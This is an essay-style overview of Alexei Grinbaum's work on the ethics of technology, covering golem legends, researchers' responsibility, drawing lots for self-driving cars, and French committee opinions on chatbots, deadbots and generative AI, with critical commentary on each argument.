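# Alexei Grinbaum on machine language, ethics and the moral agency of AI

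## From quantum physics to the ethics of new technology

Alexei Grinbaum is a physicist and philosopher at the Saclay centre of the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission. He works on the foundations of quantum theory and on the ethics of new technology, including robots and artificial intelligence. He argues that good and evil should remain human concepts, that machines should not become moral agents, and that people need to know when a machine is speaking to them.

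A *moral agent* is a being whose choices others can judge right or wrong, and whom they can hold responsible for those choices. A being has *moral status* if its interests count morally for their own sake. A newborn baby has moral status but is not a moral agent, so an argument that machines should not be moral agents does not settle whether they could have moral status. A *language model*, the kind of program that chatbots run on, learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

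Grinbaum studied theoretical physics at St Petersburg State University and then took a diploma in cognitive science and a doctorate at the École Polytechnique, according to his page at the CEA. In his thesis, *The Significance of Information in Quantum Theory*, he builds quantum theory on the information an observer acquires, and he allows any physical system to count as an observer. He belongs to LARSIM, a philosophy of science group at Saclay. Cairn.info, a portal for French journals, lists him as a director of research and as chair of the CEA's digital ethics committee. He has also sat on France's national committee for digital ethics. According to a biography from the CCNE, the French national ethics committee for health and the life sciences, his main interest is quantum foundations and he "also writes" about ethics.

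Grinbaum began working on ethics in 2003, according to the author's note to his essay in *Responsabilité éthique face aux biotechnologies*, a dossier from the Swiss association Philosophie.ch. The note lists his subjects as uncertainty about the future, the basis of the precautionary principle and, more recently, the role of stories in how people see new technologies.

### Nanotechnology and the golem

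In 2003, people were worried about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Hardly any of it existed yet, so no one could calculate its risks. In 2004, Grinbaum and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed a form of prudence for such cases, which Dupuy calls "ongoing normative assessment". Roughly, people should treat a future catastrophe as real and keep working to avert it, instead of relying on a single cost-benefit analysis.

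A field called nanoethics grew up around these questions, though Nurock (2010), in *Nanoethics*, observed that the word had no clear definition. Grinbaum worked in the field partly as the French coordinator of observatoryNano, a European Commission nanotechnology observatory. His CEA page links to the project's toolkit for "ethical reflection and communication". The word "communication" points to a known worry about the field. Nadja Eggert, an ethicist who also writes in the Swiss dossier, cites Nurock and the philosopher Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent, who asked whether work that starts from a wish for public acceptance still deserves to be called ethics.

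"The nanotechnological golem" (2010), Grinbaum's own contribution, uses a legend to explain what moral choice looks like for a scientist who makes something new. In Jewish tradition, a golem is a living being that a person makes, often out of clay and with the help of holy words. In a medieval version from the Rhineland, the prophet Jeremiah makes a golem so perfect that it can talk. It tells him that when people meet in the street, they will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the person in front of them. When Jeremiah asks what he should do, the golem says, "Undo me," and he does.

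Thorstensen (2017), in *Creating Golems*, the most detailed critique of the paper, quotes the central comparison, which connects Jeremiah's story to nanotechnology. Jeremiah was not content to know how to make a man and had to make one. The modern "technoscientist", half scholar and half engineer, is in the same position, because he counts as true only knowledge he can turn into working know-how. Since he cannot leave such knowledge unused, the moral question arises as soon as he has it, before there is a product to regulate.

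Grinbaum calls what the legend and the laboratory share a *motif*, a pattern of functions and relations that recurs in both myth and technology. The comparison includes a maker, a made thing that passes for something else, and a public that has to live with it. It leaves out the clay, the holy letters and the prophet's standing with God. Grinbaum does not treat science as a kind of myth. In later work he grants that science can look like modern magic to a layperson, but adds that the layperson knows living scientists and engineers are behind it and holds them responsible. Equating science with myth would leave out these people, who are the subject of his ethics.

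### What "responsible" means

In the years that followed, the European Commission took up "responsible research and innovation", a policy approach that asks researchers to consider the social effects of their work while they do it. *Responsible research and innovation*, an account of the idea's rise in Brussels, suggests that the approach partly reflected the limits of earlier ways of managing contested technologies such as genetically modified organisms. Grinbaum and the social scientist Chris Groves (2013) asked in *What Is “Responsible” about Responsible Innovation* what the word "responsible" commits anyone to. Grinbaum (2015) condensed their chapter for a French medical journal in *The old-new meaning of the researcher’s responsibility*.

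Grinbaum says our situation is new technologically but not ethically. Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher, had written that technological societies bear an unprecedented responsibility to future generations, which might suggest that we need a new ethics. Grinbaum thinks this may lead nowhere, because people who throw out moral concepts refined over centuries are left "without any obvious path to take".

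The other answer is to demand that innovators prove with complete certainty that their products are safe. This still requires forecasting, because somebody has to foresee what the worst case might be and judge whether the benefits are worth it. Nobody can say when precaution should end, either, so a society gets stuck between a ban and a free-for-all, neither of which it can justify. But Grinbaum is just as impatient with scientists who reply that there is no innovation without risk, since people stopped trusting confident experts after Chernobyl and contaminated blood products.

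This works well against a demand for certainty, but less well against precaution as regulators often practise it. In an interview in *Responsabilité éthique face aux biotechnologies*, the political scientist Marc Audétat describes a precautionary principle that has become active, calling for more research and for monitoring after release, neither of which requires foreseeing everything.

In place of the two answers, Grinbaum offers two older models, one of which is the parent. Parents cannot control what their children will do as adults, but they owe it to other people to raise them with some regard for others. Innovators likewise release something that takes on a "life" of its own. The article fits awkwardly with his later view that machines belong outside morality. He writes that technology itself, and not only the innovator, must not "be evil", that engineers can translate virtues into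 technical specifications, and that the autonomy of modern devices demands "a special, intermediate social and moral status". One can reconcile this with the later position if the virtues really belong to the maker, as a sound bridge is to the credit of its engineer. The article partly supports this reading, since Grinbaum always places blame on a human being. But in 2015 he distinguished between human and machine less sharply than he later would.

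The other model is political and comes from Hannah Arendt. She held that a person bears collective responsibility when she must answer for something she has not done, and must do so because she belongs to a group that she cannot leave by any voluntary act. Grinbaum applies this to his own field, arguing that all specialists in quantum theory share political responsibility for a world with nuclear weapons, whether or not they ever worked on such weapons. This responsibility implies neither guilt nor legal liability. Arendt's second condition fits a nation better than a profession, though, because one can leave a profession.

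In 2008 the Commission recommended a code of conduct under which nanotechnology researchers would remain "accountable" for the effects of their work on present and future generations. When scientists protested, the Commission replied that it meant only moral responsibility. In the Swiss dossier Grinbaum calls that reassurance false. He argues that when the media and codes of conduct keep holding scientists responsible, the practice already has every feature of a verdict except legal force, and that law tends to grow out of repeated practice. He predicts that this moral responsibility will become legal, but he names no case in which that has happened.

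### Rabbi Loew and Victor Frankenstein

The chapter and the 2015 article both discuss two stories about makers. In the first, Rabbi Judah Loew makes a golem in 1580 to protect the Jews of Prague. It obeys him for about ten years, then runs amok in one popular version, and he unmakes it by reversing the procedure. Grinbaum compares the story with modern technology on four points, two of which match. Loew had a purpose, as innovators say they do. When the golem did harm, the community turned to Loew rather than the golem, much as the public now turns to scientists. But Loew could undo his work, whereas nobody can imagine reversing a technology that has changed the world. The golem also did as it was told, while modern devices have some autonomy. These differences are at least as useful as the similarities because they show what Loew had that an engineer today may lack.

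Unlike Loew, Victor Frankenstein makes his creature for no social purpose and cannot control or unmake it. He also keeps quiet while a court condemns an innocent person for one of its murders. Grinbaum dwells on a smaller episode, in which the creature shows itself to a poor family it has been secretly helping. The blind father welcomes it, but his children beat it and throw it out. It turns to evil only after this. Grinbaum thinks Mary Shelley gives reasons not to conclude from this that technology is neutral and society is to blame for its misuse. Frankenstein still feels responsible, and he abandons the second creature because he sees that such encounters are bound to happen when the maker is finite and has a dark side.

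So neither good intentions nor bad treatment by others clears the innovator of blame, and Grinbaum turns to character. He wants scientists to learn to balance ambition with humility, and he borrows from the Greeks the idea that success is a moral danger because successful people can never rest. This is much vaguer than a safety rule, as he concedes. He says that no one can guarantee that they have acted responsibly, and that the final judgment is not ours to make.

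### Moral luck

That concession raises a practical problem, which he took up in a 2020 article. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term *moral luck* for cases where the judgment on an act depends on things outside the agent's control. Scientists are badly exposed to it, because their work will be used in ways they didn't foresee, and those uses change the judgment on what they did years before. A physicist couldn't think about this all day and still get anything done, but never thinking about it would be what Arendt called thoughtless.

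Policy makers responded by trying to reduce the role of luck. Sand and Copeland (2020), in *Luck as a challenge for the responsible governance of science and technology*, describe responsible research and innovation as an attempt to control something "that is by definition beyond control". Grinbaum doubts that it can succeed and looks instead for an attitude scientists can adopt, which he calls "trying wholeheartedly". The phrase combines two sources. Williams valued trying over succeeding, and an eighteenth-century Jewish treatise defines wholeheartedness as purity of motive, the opposite of wavering or acting from habit. A scientist completely absorbed in her work has no room for anxiety about how she will be judged. She can work in peace, even though the public may still rightly hold her responsible.

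His example is again Jeremiah, who on this reading was wise but failed to foresee the confusion because the act of making took up all his attention. Sand and Copeland summarise the idea as a commitment to being as thorough as possible in one's assessments. That is a more comfortable doctrine than the one the legend illustrates, since Jeremiah had assessed nothing. Grinbaum sees the danger and answers that the wholeheartedness of simpletons is indeed thoughtless, but that scientists, being trained in critical thought, are rarely simpletons. This is the weakest step in the article, because training in physics does not teach scientists to foresee what other people will do with physics.

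Grinbaum has some evidence that not every scientist needs to take on the burden of ethical thinking. He was a partner in RRI-Practice, a European project on how responsible research and innovation works in practice, and he and a co-author used its data to sort scientists by how far they engage in ethical thinking. Only a fraction do so on behalf of the whole community. The only type missing from the data was the scientist who had deliberately dismissed ethics, but such scientists may be less likely to take part in a project about responsibility.

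### What an analogy can do

The obvious objection is that an analogy proves nothing, and that a golem running amok in a story is no evidence that a nanoparticle or a chatbot will. Thorstensen adds that the storyteller knows how the golem's story ends, whereas nobody knows how the technology's will. He also criticizes the 2010 paper for assuming that Jeremiah and the scientist are identical. This is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes begins by acknowledging "similarities as well as differences" between the two.

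His historical evidence is harder to answer. Antisemites, Jewish nationalists and film-makers have all used golem stories, and until about 1840 the stories were mainly about a rabbi's mastery of the holy word, which Grinbaum's comparison leaves out. According to an essay in The New Atlantis (2013), the familiar tale of Rabbi Loew reached its full form only in the twentieth century. Thorstensen traces the golem's role as protector against accusations of ritual murder to a book of 1909. The Prague story, as most people know it, is therefore younger than *Frankenstein*, which is a problem for anyone who presents it as the moral thought of the past. The Jeremiah legend, however, is medieval. *Narratives for Nanotech*, an essay on public reactions to nanotechnology, draws a warning from anthropology about Trobriand clans that told ancestor stories to justify taking other people's land, and could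 always find one that fitted.

Grinbaum has drawn three different morals from the legend of Jeremiah, so the legend itself cannot establish any of them. In 2010 he took it to be about knowledge that has to become know-how, and in 2020 about absorption in one's work. *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (2022), which he co-wrote, uses it to support the demand that people be able to tell a language model's text from a person's.

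Grinbaum writes that stories hold no direct answer to the moral questions they explore, but make the scientist reflect on what the usual rational toolkit omits. Used this way, the method helps us find good questions, such as "Can we undo this?", "Whom will people come to when it goes wrong?" and "Will they know what they are talking to?" A cost-benefit table can easily omit any of these. The answers have to come from elsewhere. Jeremiah's golem can prompt an engineer to ask whether people will mistake her product for a human being, but she would have to study people to find out how often they do and what harm it does them.

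## Robots, evil and the drawing of lots, 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019 Grinbaum applied the same method to machines that learn from data, and this time he took an answer from the old stories as well as a question. The answer was that a machine should draw lots in some human conflicts. He set it out in a Paris lecture, *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* (2017), whose title ("Delivering the computer from evil") echoes the Lord's Prayer. In 2018 he followed it with a journal article that Cairn.info lists as "Against transparency". Around the same time he defended the idea in a discussion with Frédéric Serval, who managed a data analysis department at LEGO. The telecoms company Orange published the discussion as *Randomness*.

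Grinbaum's book *Les robots et le mal* ("Robots and evil") followed in 2019. The publisher's summary begins with household robots that inform on people and chatbots that insult them. It then describes how a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a street in Arizona on 18 March 2018, and raises the question of who is responsible. According to the summary, the task is to keep artificial intelligence from replacing human beings as moral agents, not to make it benevolent.

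### The machine as informer

The argument starts from conflicts between people in which a machine supplies information. A learning machine finds patterns in large amounts of data and applies them to a single case. Sometimes this reveals something hidden that one person can use against another. A person who reveals such things is an informer, in French a *délateur*, and other people despise him. Grinbaum says the machine plays the informer's part without having chosen it, since it has no malice and takes no side. Often nobody notices the informing, because users think the machine has only helped them find a meaning in the data.

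Grinbaum shows how informers work with a story from Philostratus's life of Apollonius of Tyana, a holy man of the first century. While Apollonius waits in a Roman prison for the emperor to try him, he talks to the other prisoners. One is a man from Cilicia who inherited a fortune late in life. He has done nothing, but informers have pointed out that his money would help him if he ever decided to plot against the emperor. Another has planted fruit trees and vines on a small island at the mouth of a river. Informers said he must be hiding there because he had crimes on his conscience.

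In both cases someone takes a generalisation that may well be true of rich men or islanders, puts it in the form "if..., then...", and uses it to lock up one man, though it proves nothing about him. Grinbaum thinks users of learning machines do the same when they read a correlation the machine has found as a hidden cause. Because the result often comes without an explanation, the accused person is like Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the reasons for the case against him.

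This describes some real software quite well. In *Véhicules autonomes et biais algorithmiques*, the philosopher Marc-Antoine Pencolé (2021) discusses COMPAS, a program that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it disadvantaged black defendants. Its owner replied that the code took no account of race, but in training the program had picked up traits correlated with race, most obviously where a person lives. A defendant with a high score is in much the same position as the man on the island.

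But the prison story suggests a different remedy from Grinbaum's. The obvious way to help the man on the island is to ask for evidence about him in particular and release him if there is none. The idea of drawing lots comes only from another story.

### "Am I an informer?"

In the Book of Joshua, the Israelites have just taken Jericho, and God has forbidden them to keep any of its property on pain of death. They then lose a battle at Ai, a much smaller place. God tells Joshua that someone has broken the ban and that the culprit must be burned, but does not name him. In the Talmud, Joshua asks for the name, and God answers, "Am I an informer?" (the Aramaic text has the Latin word *delator*, spelled in Hebrew letters). God then tells him to cast lots.

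The lot falls on a man called Achan, who protests by asking what would have happened if it had fallen on Joshua. Joshua begs him to confess, because the tribes will also divide the promised land by lot. Achan confesses at once. On Grinbaum's reading, he has understood that everyone's trust in the procedure is at stake, not his own life.

In the story, God has the information but refuses to hand it over, because doing so would draw him into a human judgment. Grinbaum wants the machine to refuse too. He thinks it has a greater need to do so, because the people in the story trust God by definition, while a machine that informs on its users may lose their trust.

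This comparison is shakier than the one with the prison. Achan is guilty, and the lot reveals what God already knows. The pedestrians in front of a car have done nothing, and there is no fact about which of them deserves to die. Grinbaum partly avoids this difficulty in the lecture by saying that people's task is to seek the truth, "or rather create" it. (The English version of the Orange exchange says the reverse: "seek, rather than create".) But a procedure that creates guilt is frightening, and Achan would be right to protest against it. The division of the land is a better model for the car. If no tribe has a stronger claim than another to a given valley, drawing lots can decide who gets it without accusing anybody.

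### The words "good" and "evil"

Grinbaum argues that a machine should stay out of moral judgment because it learns the words *bien* and *mal* by analysing human sentences, and knows these words without knowing good and evil. It imitates what people have said and has no criterion of truth of its own.

The "evil" in his titles also comes from this idea. In the Bible *ha-satan*, "the accuser", is more a role than a name. The Gospel of John calls the devil the father of lies. Drawing on the anthropologist René Girard, Grinbaum takes this to describe a kind of imitation in which truth and falsehood are not separate. He sees the same mechanism in social networks that spread false news because their algorithms repeat what people repeat. Orange announced the book under the title *Satanas Ex Machina*. Grinbaum uses the devil to describe a function, and he says explicitly that the machine has neither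 a personality nor a moral choice.

Grinbaum concludes that designers should remove the machine from the field in which people judge one another, and that they can do this only by using chance, because drawing lots is the one procedure that is neither good nor bad.

If a machine does not know good from evil, it is already outside morality, like a falling rock, and it is not obvious why it would need to draw lots. Grinbaum answers that people project their own morality onto the machine because it learns from human data and imitates human behaviour. His argument therefore depends more on human psychology than on machines, and one could test it by checking whether people blame a car less if it has drawn lots. He offers no evidence that they do.

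### A vote, a function or a lottery

His main example is the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must decide whether a runaway tram kills people on one track or another. Both outcomes are morally unacceptable, though one may kill more people. In the modern version, the software of a self-driving car has to decide. Grinbaum told Serval that this is a model and not a real situation, since a real car has little time and limited data. Pencolé thinks this difference invalidates the example, because a real car would weigh a combination of risks, which is not a moral evaluation. Keeling (2019) argues in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that such cases can still inform the ethics of these cars. For Grinbaum, the model only has to isolate the question of whether a developer should code moral values into the machine so that it can decide.

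One option is to let the public choose. Grinbaum took part in a debate on the subject with the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, who asked readers of a newspaper article, *Voiture autonome* (2017), what risks they would accept for themselves, other passengers and passers-by. Bonnefon was also one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website that asked visitors whom a car should spare. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to Dumouchel's *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* (2019). On average, people preferred to save the young over the old, but also the slim over the overweight and executives over the homeless.

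Grinbaum objects that a rule fixed in advance will never be entirely satisfactory, because human judgment on an accident also depends on consequences that are still uncertain. He would soon make much the same argument about scientists and moral luck. His objection to voting is rather weak, since it applies to every rule, including a rule to draw lots. Pencolé makes the better objection that an average of opinions shows what people think and not what is right, as the preference for executives illustrates.

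The other option is to have the car minimise some quantity, such as the number of deaths. This seems logical, since a machine can only calculate. Serval pointed out that a person always picks the goal. An algorithm that adjusts air fares, for example, serves the route's profits because somebody decided that it should. Grinbaum agreed. He objects to any such function because it puts numbers on values, while a moral dilemma is a much deeper conflict than "7 > 4". He said he does not know whether justice is more important than freedom, and that he decides by context and instinct. He thinks it is impossible for programmers to meet a demand to encode a ranking that people themselves refuse to make.

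That argument is convincing about justice and freedom, but less so about a choice between one death and five. Someone who would rather save five people than one is counting each life once, without ranking anyone's life above anyone else's.

### What a coin would cost

Grinbaum gives no numerical example, so this one is invented. A car must hit either one person or five, and whoever it hits will die. Its designers could program it to minimise deaths or to toss a fair coin. They could also program a weighted lottery, in which each of the six people holds one ticket and the car spares the winner's group, giving the five a 5/6 chance of survival.

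| Rule | Expected deaths | Lone person's chance of survival | Chance of survival for each of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin | ½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted lottery | 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5 ≈ 1.67 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Compared with minimising, the coin costs two more lives per accident on average. The weighted lottery costs two more in every three accidents.

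Grinbaum could accept these figures. He told Serval that chance is "not a means of erasing harm", and that the question is not how to prevent the car from killing anyone. He could add that anyone who sums deaths has already sided with the optimiser. The American philosopher John Taurek argued along these lines in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the best-known defence of tossing a coin between one life and five. Taurek reasoned that nobody suffers five deaths; each person has one life to lose, and a coin gives everyone the same chance of keeping it. But Taurek wanted to be fair to the people in danger, whereas Grinbaum wants to keep the machine out of moral judgment. It would be hard to justify that aim to the families of two extra victims.

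If the six people had to pick a rule beforehand, each with an equal chance of being any one of the six, they would all have reason to choose the one that minimises deaths. Each would have a 5/6 chance of surviving under that rule, about 0.72 under the weighted lottery and 1/2 with the coin. This ought to trouble Grinbaum, who cares a great deal about trust in the procedure. His proposal looks best when the numbers are equal. With one person on each side, drawing lots causes no extra deaths, and designers don't have to rank two people by something like age or social position.

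### Chance that only looks like chance

Serval objected that computers ordinarily produce pseudo-random numbers from a formula, so the same code will give the same sequence on his machine today and on a colleague's in ten days. Grinbaum had heard a similar objection from Serge Abiteboul, a computer scientist and member of the French Academy of Sciences, who believes the idea can work only with irreducible randomness, such as that of a quantum random number generator. Grinbaum, himself a specialist in quantum information, replied that apparent randomness is enough, because the ethical point requires only that users think the choice is random. He gave the example of programs with "undefined behaviour", where the description of the compiler (the software that translates a program for the machine) leaves some results open, so that they look random even to the programmer.

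This deals with the technical objection, and a manufacturer who still worried could fit a quantum generator. But it creates a worse problem, because if belief is enough, a manufacturer could have the car rank pedestrians in secret and tell everyone it had tossed a coin. By Grinbaum's test, this would be acceptable until somebody leaked the code. Serval asked whether this was turning into faith, and Grinbaum said he preferred the word "trust". In the abstract of a talk on the book, MIAI Grenoble Alpes' *Conférence « Les robots et le mal » d'Alexei Grinbaum*, he goes further and describes the ability to take a system out of human judgment, by "reducing transparency in favor of opacity", as an essential value in machine ethics.

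Grinbaum seems to confuse unpredictable results with secret rules. Anyone can inspect the balls and the drum before a lottery draw and still be unable to predict the number. A car maker could likewise publish the odds and let inspectors check the random number generator, which would give people a reason for their trust. Secret rules make things worse for Joseph K., whose trouble is that he cannot find out what the court is doing.

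Grinbaum admits that many people would not accept even an honest lottery. He mentions APB and Parcoursup, the French platforms for admission to higher education, and says that people find a random draw unacceptable and even unfair, though this is slowly changing. Webb, Patel and colleagues (2018) quote a blunt version of this reaction in the title of a conference paper on algorithms, *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*. The chapter "Never will a throw of die abolish trust" in Grinbaum's book is about how to keep people's trust, which he concedes is very difficult. Public rejection is a bigger problem for his theory than for many other moral theories, because drawing lots will hardly stop people from judging the machine if they reject the lots.

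### Who chooses the odds

Designers who use lots must also decide when the car should draw them and when it should simply brake, whether to include the passenger in the draw along with the pedestrians, and whether the odds should be one in two or five in six. Pencolé, who cites Grinbaum's 2018 article, objects that designers still have to make an informed choice, because even where no solution is morally satisfactory, some violate any standard of justice. For example, a car with no programmed way of avoiding a collision sacrifices by default whoever is crossing in front of it.

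If designers have to choose the odds, Grinbaum could welcome this, because he wants good and evil to remain human concepts and people would be making the moral decision. But people also make the decision when they write a rule to minimise deaths, and they can answer for that rule. If human decision-making is what keeps machines outside morality, drawing lots is only one way to achieve this, and he needs it to be the only way. He would have to argue from psychology instead, saying that the public sees a car as a judge when it calculates but not when it draws lots.

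The official bodies that studied automated vehicles did not adopt his solution. In June 2017, the month of his lecture, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules in BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), none of which mentions lots. Like Grinbaum, the commission holds that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. It also bans any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, a requirement that a lottery would meet. But it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and a coin toss between one person and five would work against that aim. It adds that those who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who are not involved, whereas a fair draw between a passenger and a bystander would sacrifice the bystander half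 the time.

The French opinion, *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), came from CNPEN, the country's pilot national committee for digital ethics, of which Grinbaum was a member. The committee discussed the dilemma of the unavoidable accident but made no recommendation on it, and none of its nineteen recommendations mentions lots. It shares his worry about machines passing for moral agents. It objects to stories in which the car "chooses" whom to run over, and to the phrase "delegation of driving", which could put the machine on the same moral or even legal level as a human being. It proposes changing the vocabulary, starting with "automated driving vehicle" in place of "autonomous vehicle". This would be much cheaper than having cars draw lots and would lead to fewer deaths, though the committee offers no more proof than Grinbaum does that its remedy would change how people think. The committee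 also wants designs to be transparent to users and certifying authorities, which is hard to reconcile with a draw that only has to look random.

The German commission is more definite than Grinbaum about who should answer for harm. It holds that accountability shifts from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of the systems, and to the bodies that make the infrastructure, policy and legal decisions. According to the summary of *Les robots et le mal*, chance frees the machine from the responsibility that people want to place on it, but this does not settle who is responsible instead. In the lecture, Grinbaum wants computer scientists to say loudly that an engineer does not necessarily control what he has made, which manufacturers could use to deny responsibility. His earlier work rules out that defence, because neither Rabbi Loew nor a parent escapes responsibility by losing control.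 A lottery would have had nothing to decide in the Arizona case, because stopping for the woman crossing the street would not have required the car to kill anyone else.

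## Advice on chatbots and generative AI since 2020

Soon after *Les robots et le mal* came out, Grinbaum joined the CNPEN, a committee that advised the French government on digital ethics. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, had asked for such a body in July 2019, and it first met that December. Germain, Kirchner and Tessier (2022) recall in *Pour une éthique du numérique*, a book by its members, that the committee was an experiment from the start. It was meant to prepare for a permanent committee like France's existing one for health and the life sciences.

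The CNPEN could only advise, so no company or ministry had to follow its opinions, even though they often use the word "must". The opinions mattered only if lawmakers, engineers or other committees took them up, as some did. The Comité d'éthique du CNRS (2024), which advises France's national research centre, cited the CNPEN among the bodies whose work is useful for understanding chatbots.

A decree of 23 May 2024 created the permanent committee, the CCNEN, which is also purely advisory. It had no president for its first nine months. Claude Kirchner, the computer scientist who had directed the pilot committee (CNPEN), was appointed in February 2025, according to the CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025). The twenty members followed in September. The minister for digital affairs chose Grinbaum, according to the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant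 nomination* (2025). At least six of the twenty, including him, had sat on the CNPEN.

### Projection

Grinbaum led the work on the CNPEN's Opinion No. 3, *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), with Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist who studies emotion in spoken exchanges with machines. The members present adopted it unanimously on 15 September 2021. It contains 13 recommendations, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. About 100 people and institutions had replied to the committee's earlier public consultation. Some treated a chatbot almost as a person, others as a harmless tool.

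The opinion centers on projection, people's habit of attributing thought, will and even gender to anything that talks to them. The committee traces this habit back to the ancient oracles. With chatbots the illusion usually passes, but it can last, and a maker can strengthen it by choosing a certain voice or manner of speaking for the program. Telling users that they are talking to a machine helps, but some become emotionally involved even when they know it.

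The committee therefore wants to limit projection according to the use rather than abolish it, because an illusion that is harmful in one setting may help a patient follow a treatment in another. It is strict only in saying that users should never see a chatbot as a responsible person, "even by projection". That sentence probably came from Grinbaum. He and Laurynas Adomaitis, a colleague at the CEA, repeat it almost word for word in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) and credit it to *Les robots et le mal*.

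It is also the hardest demand in the opinion to meet, because if projection is unavoidable, as the committee says, no design can guarantee that users will never blame the machine. The committee then makes a more modest recommendation, that manufacturers limit how far they personify a chatbot and warn users about the effect. Responsibility stays with people, and the user, the developer, the manufacturer and whoever selected the training data share it in proportions that vary from case to case.

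### What the committee asked of chatbot makers

Under the disclosure rule, anyone talking to a chatbot must be told clearly that it is a machine, though how and when they are told can vary. French law had no comparable rule in 2021. Since July 2019, California had required bots that sell products or seek votes to identify themselves, and the European Union's draft AI Act contained a similar duty.

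Manipulation is more difficult, because some of it is well meant. The committee imagines a chatbot that refuses to order a fast-food meal for someone who has not exercised enough, and asks whether it should pretend that the restaurant has run out or explain the medical reasons. The committee considers manipulation morally problematic however useful it is, but it allows a manufacturer to build in the power to influence users if those users know about it, consent to it and can withdraw their consent at any time.

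The recommendation's weak point is consent. It assumes that free and informed consent still makes sense when a chatbot nudges people, though the CNPEN had questioned this in its own consultation. Someone who agrees to a little encouragement about exercise has hardly agreed to whatever sentences the program finds effective three months later.

The committee recommends that a chatbot neither return insults nor report them to an authority. This is close to Grinbaum's worry about the machine as informer, but the remedy is much simpler than drawing lots, which no recommendation in either of his chatbot opinions mentions. The recommendation fits awkwardly with the design principle that a chatbot should be able to save parts of a conversation as evidence.

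The committee worries about emotional attachment partly because many developers measure success by how long a user keeps talking. If people tend to reply to insults, a program that learns to prolong conversations might start insulting them. The committee asks public authorities to regulate chatbots in toys, and it asks makers of medical chatbots to prevent excessive trust in them. It also says developers should simulate emotion only as far as the product's purpose requires.

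That last test works for a banking assistant, which has no need to sound hurt. It hardly restricts products like the hologram "virtual girlfriend" sold by the Japanese company Gatebox, which the committee also describes. Such a product is meant to create attachment, so almost any amount of simulated affection is proportionate to its purpose. For these products, the committee mostly asks for research into long-term effects.

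### Chatbots that imitate the dead

A "deadbot" is a chatbot that imitates the way a dead person spoke or wrote. The committee's main example is a young Canadian who used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* reproduces part of the exchange, in which he asks whether it is really her, the program replies that of course it is, and he answers that she died. He knew he was talking to a program, so a disclosure rule would have made no difference to him.

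The committee places deadbots in a long line of ways to remember people, from writing to video, but notes that deadbots differ in producing new sentences. In 2018 a Japanese company offered families a robot with a printed mask of the dead person's face. It ran for 49 days, the traditional period of mourning, and reproduced only words that the person had really spoken. A deadbot's sentences are at most things the person could have said, yet they affect the mourner as if the person had really said them.

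The CNPEN wants a broad public debate followed by a specific law, and it leaves open whether that law should ban deadbots. If the law permits them, the committee wants rules on the dead person's consent, the use of their data, the program's name and vocabulary, and how long it may run. Consent is a poor safeguard because the dead cannot withdraw it. A time limit looks more useful, since it would work even for a user who no longer wants to stop.

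### Opinion No. 7

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 February 2023 Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister responsible for the digital transition, asked the CNPEN for advice on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content. The committee adopted its answer, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), on 30 June. The answer contains 22 recommendations, ten on design and research and twelve on governance. Grinbaum was again one of the lead authors, with Devillers and the roboticist Raja Chatila.

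The committee says designers should train models on good sources, test them for bias and let people attack them before release to find out how they can go wrong. Designers should publish the results of both kinds of test with the model. They should also avoid what the committee calls, in English, "overpolicing", which means altering a model's language more than the proven risks justify. Public authorities should treat generative AI as high-risk under the AI Act, and should bring it into schools only after studying its effects on learning. The committee wants the law to hold responsible both the providers of the underlying models and the companies that build applications on them.

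Much of this extends Opinion No. 3, which the new opinion quotes, to a more powerful technology. The new opinion adds a more detailed account of projection, in which users may attribute knowledge, feelings or moral qualities such as kindness to a model. The committee thinks that attributing moral qualities can go as far as blaming a machine, which "by its essence" can bear no responsibility.

The bigger change concerns disclosure. Once somebody pastes a chatbot's text into an email or an essay, the reader cannot see the notice that appeared in the chat window. The committee therefore asks designers to watermark the text itself and lawmakers to make this compulsory. If a text deceives someone, people must be able to trace it and find out whether it came from a speaker who can be held responsible for it.

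The opinion cites both papers that Grinbaum wrote with Adomaitis. Because he helped write all three, the opinion should not count as independent support for the papers.

### Language models as dual-use research

The later of these papers applies a category from biology, "dual use research of concern", to language models. The term covers research that promises real benefits but that others could directly misuse to threaten public health or security. The standard example is the bird flu virus that scientists altered to spread through the air between mammals, in order, they said, to prepare for a pandemic. An American advisory board drew up seven criteria for such work in 2007, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt each of them to language models. For example, making a population more susceptible to a germ becomes making people more dependent on machine text. Criteria this loose would cover a lot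 of software, including search engines. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge another problem, which is that governments enforced the rules largely through research grants, while private companies pay for most large language models. They see much of the label's value as symbolic and political.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis's five recommendations overlap heavily with Opinion No. 7, and both texts use the word "overpolicing". They differ in emphasis on responsibility. The committee wants to place legal responsibility firmly on providers and on those who deploy their models, while Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to shift some of the burden from the manufacturer to the rest of the chain, including users. They reuse Grinbaum's comparison of innovators with parents, this time to argue that a maker's responsibility has limits, although a maker, unlike a parent, sells access to what it creates.

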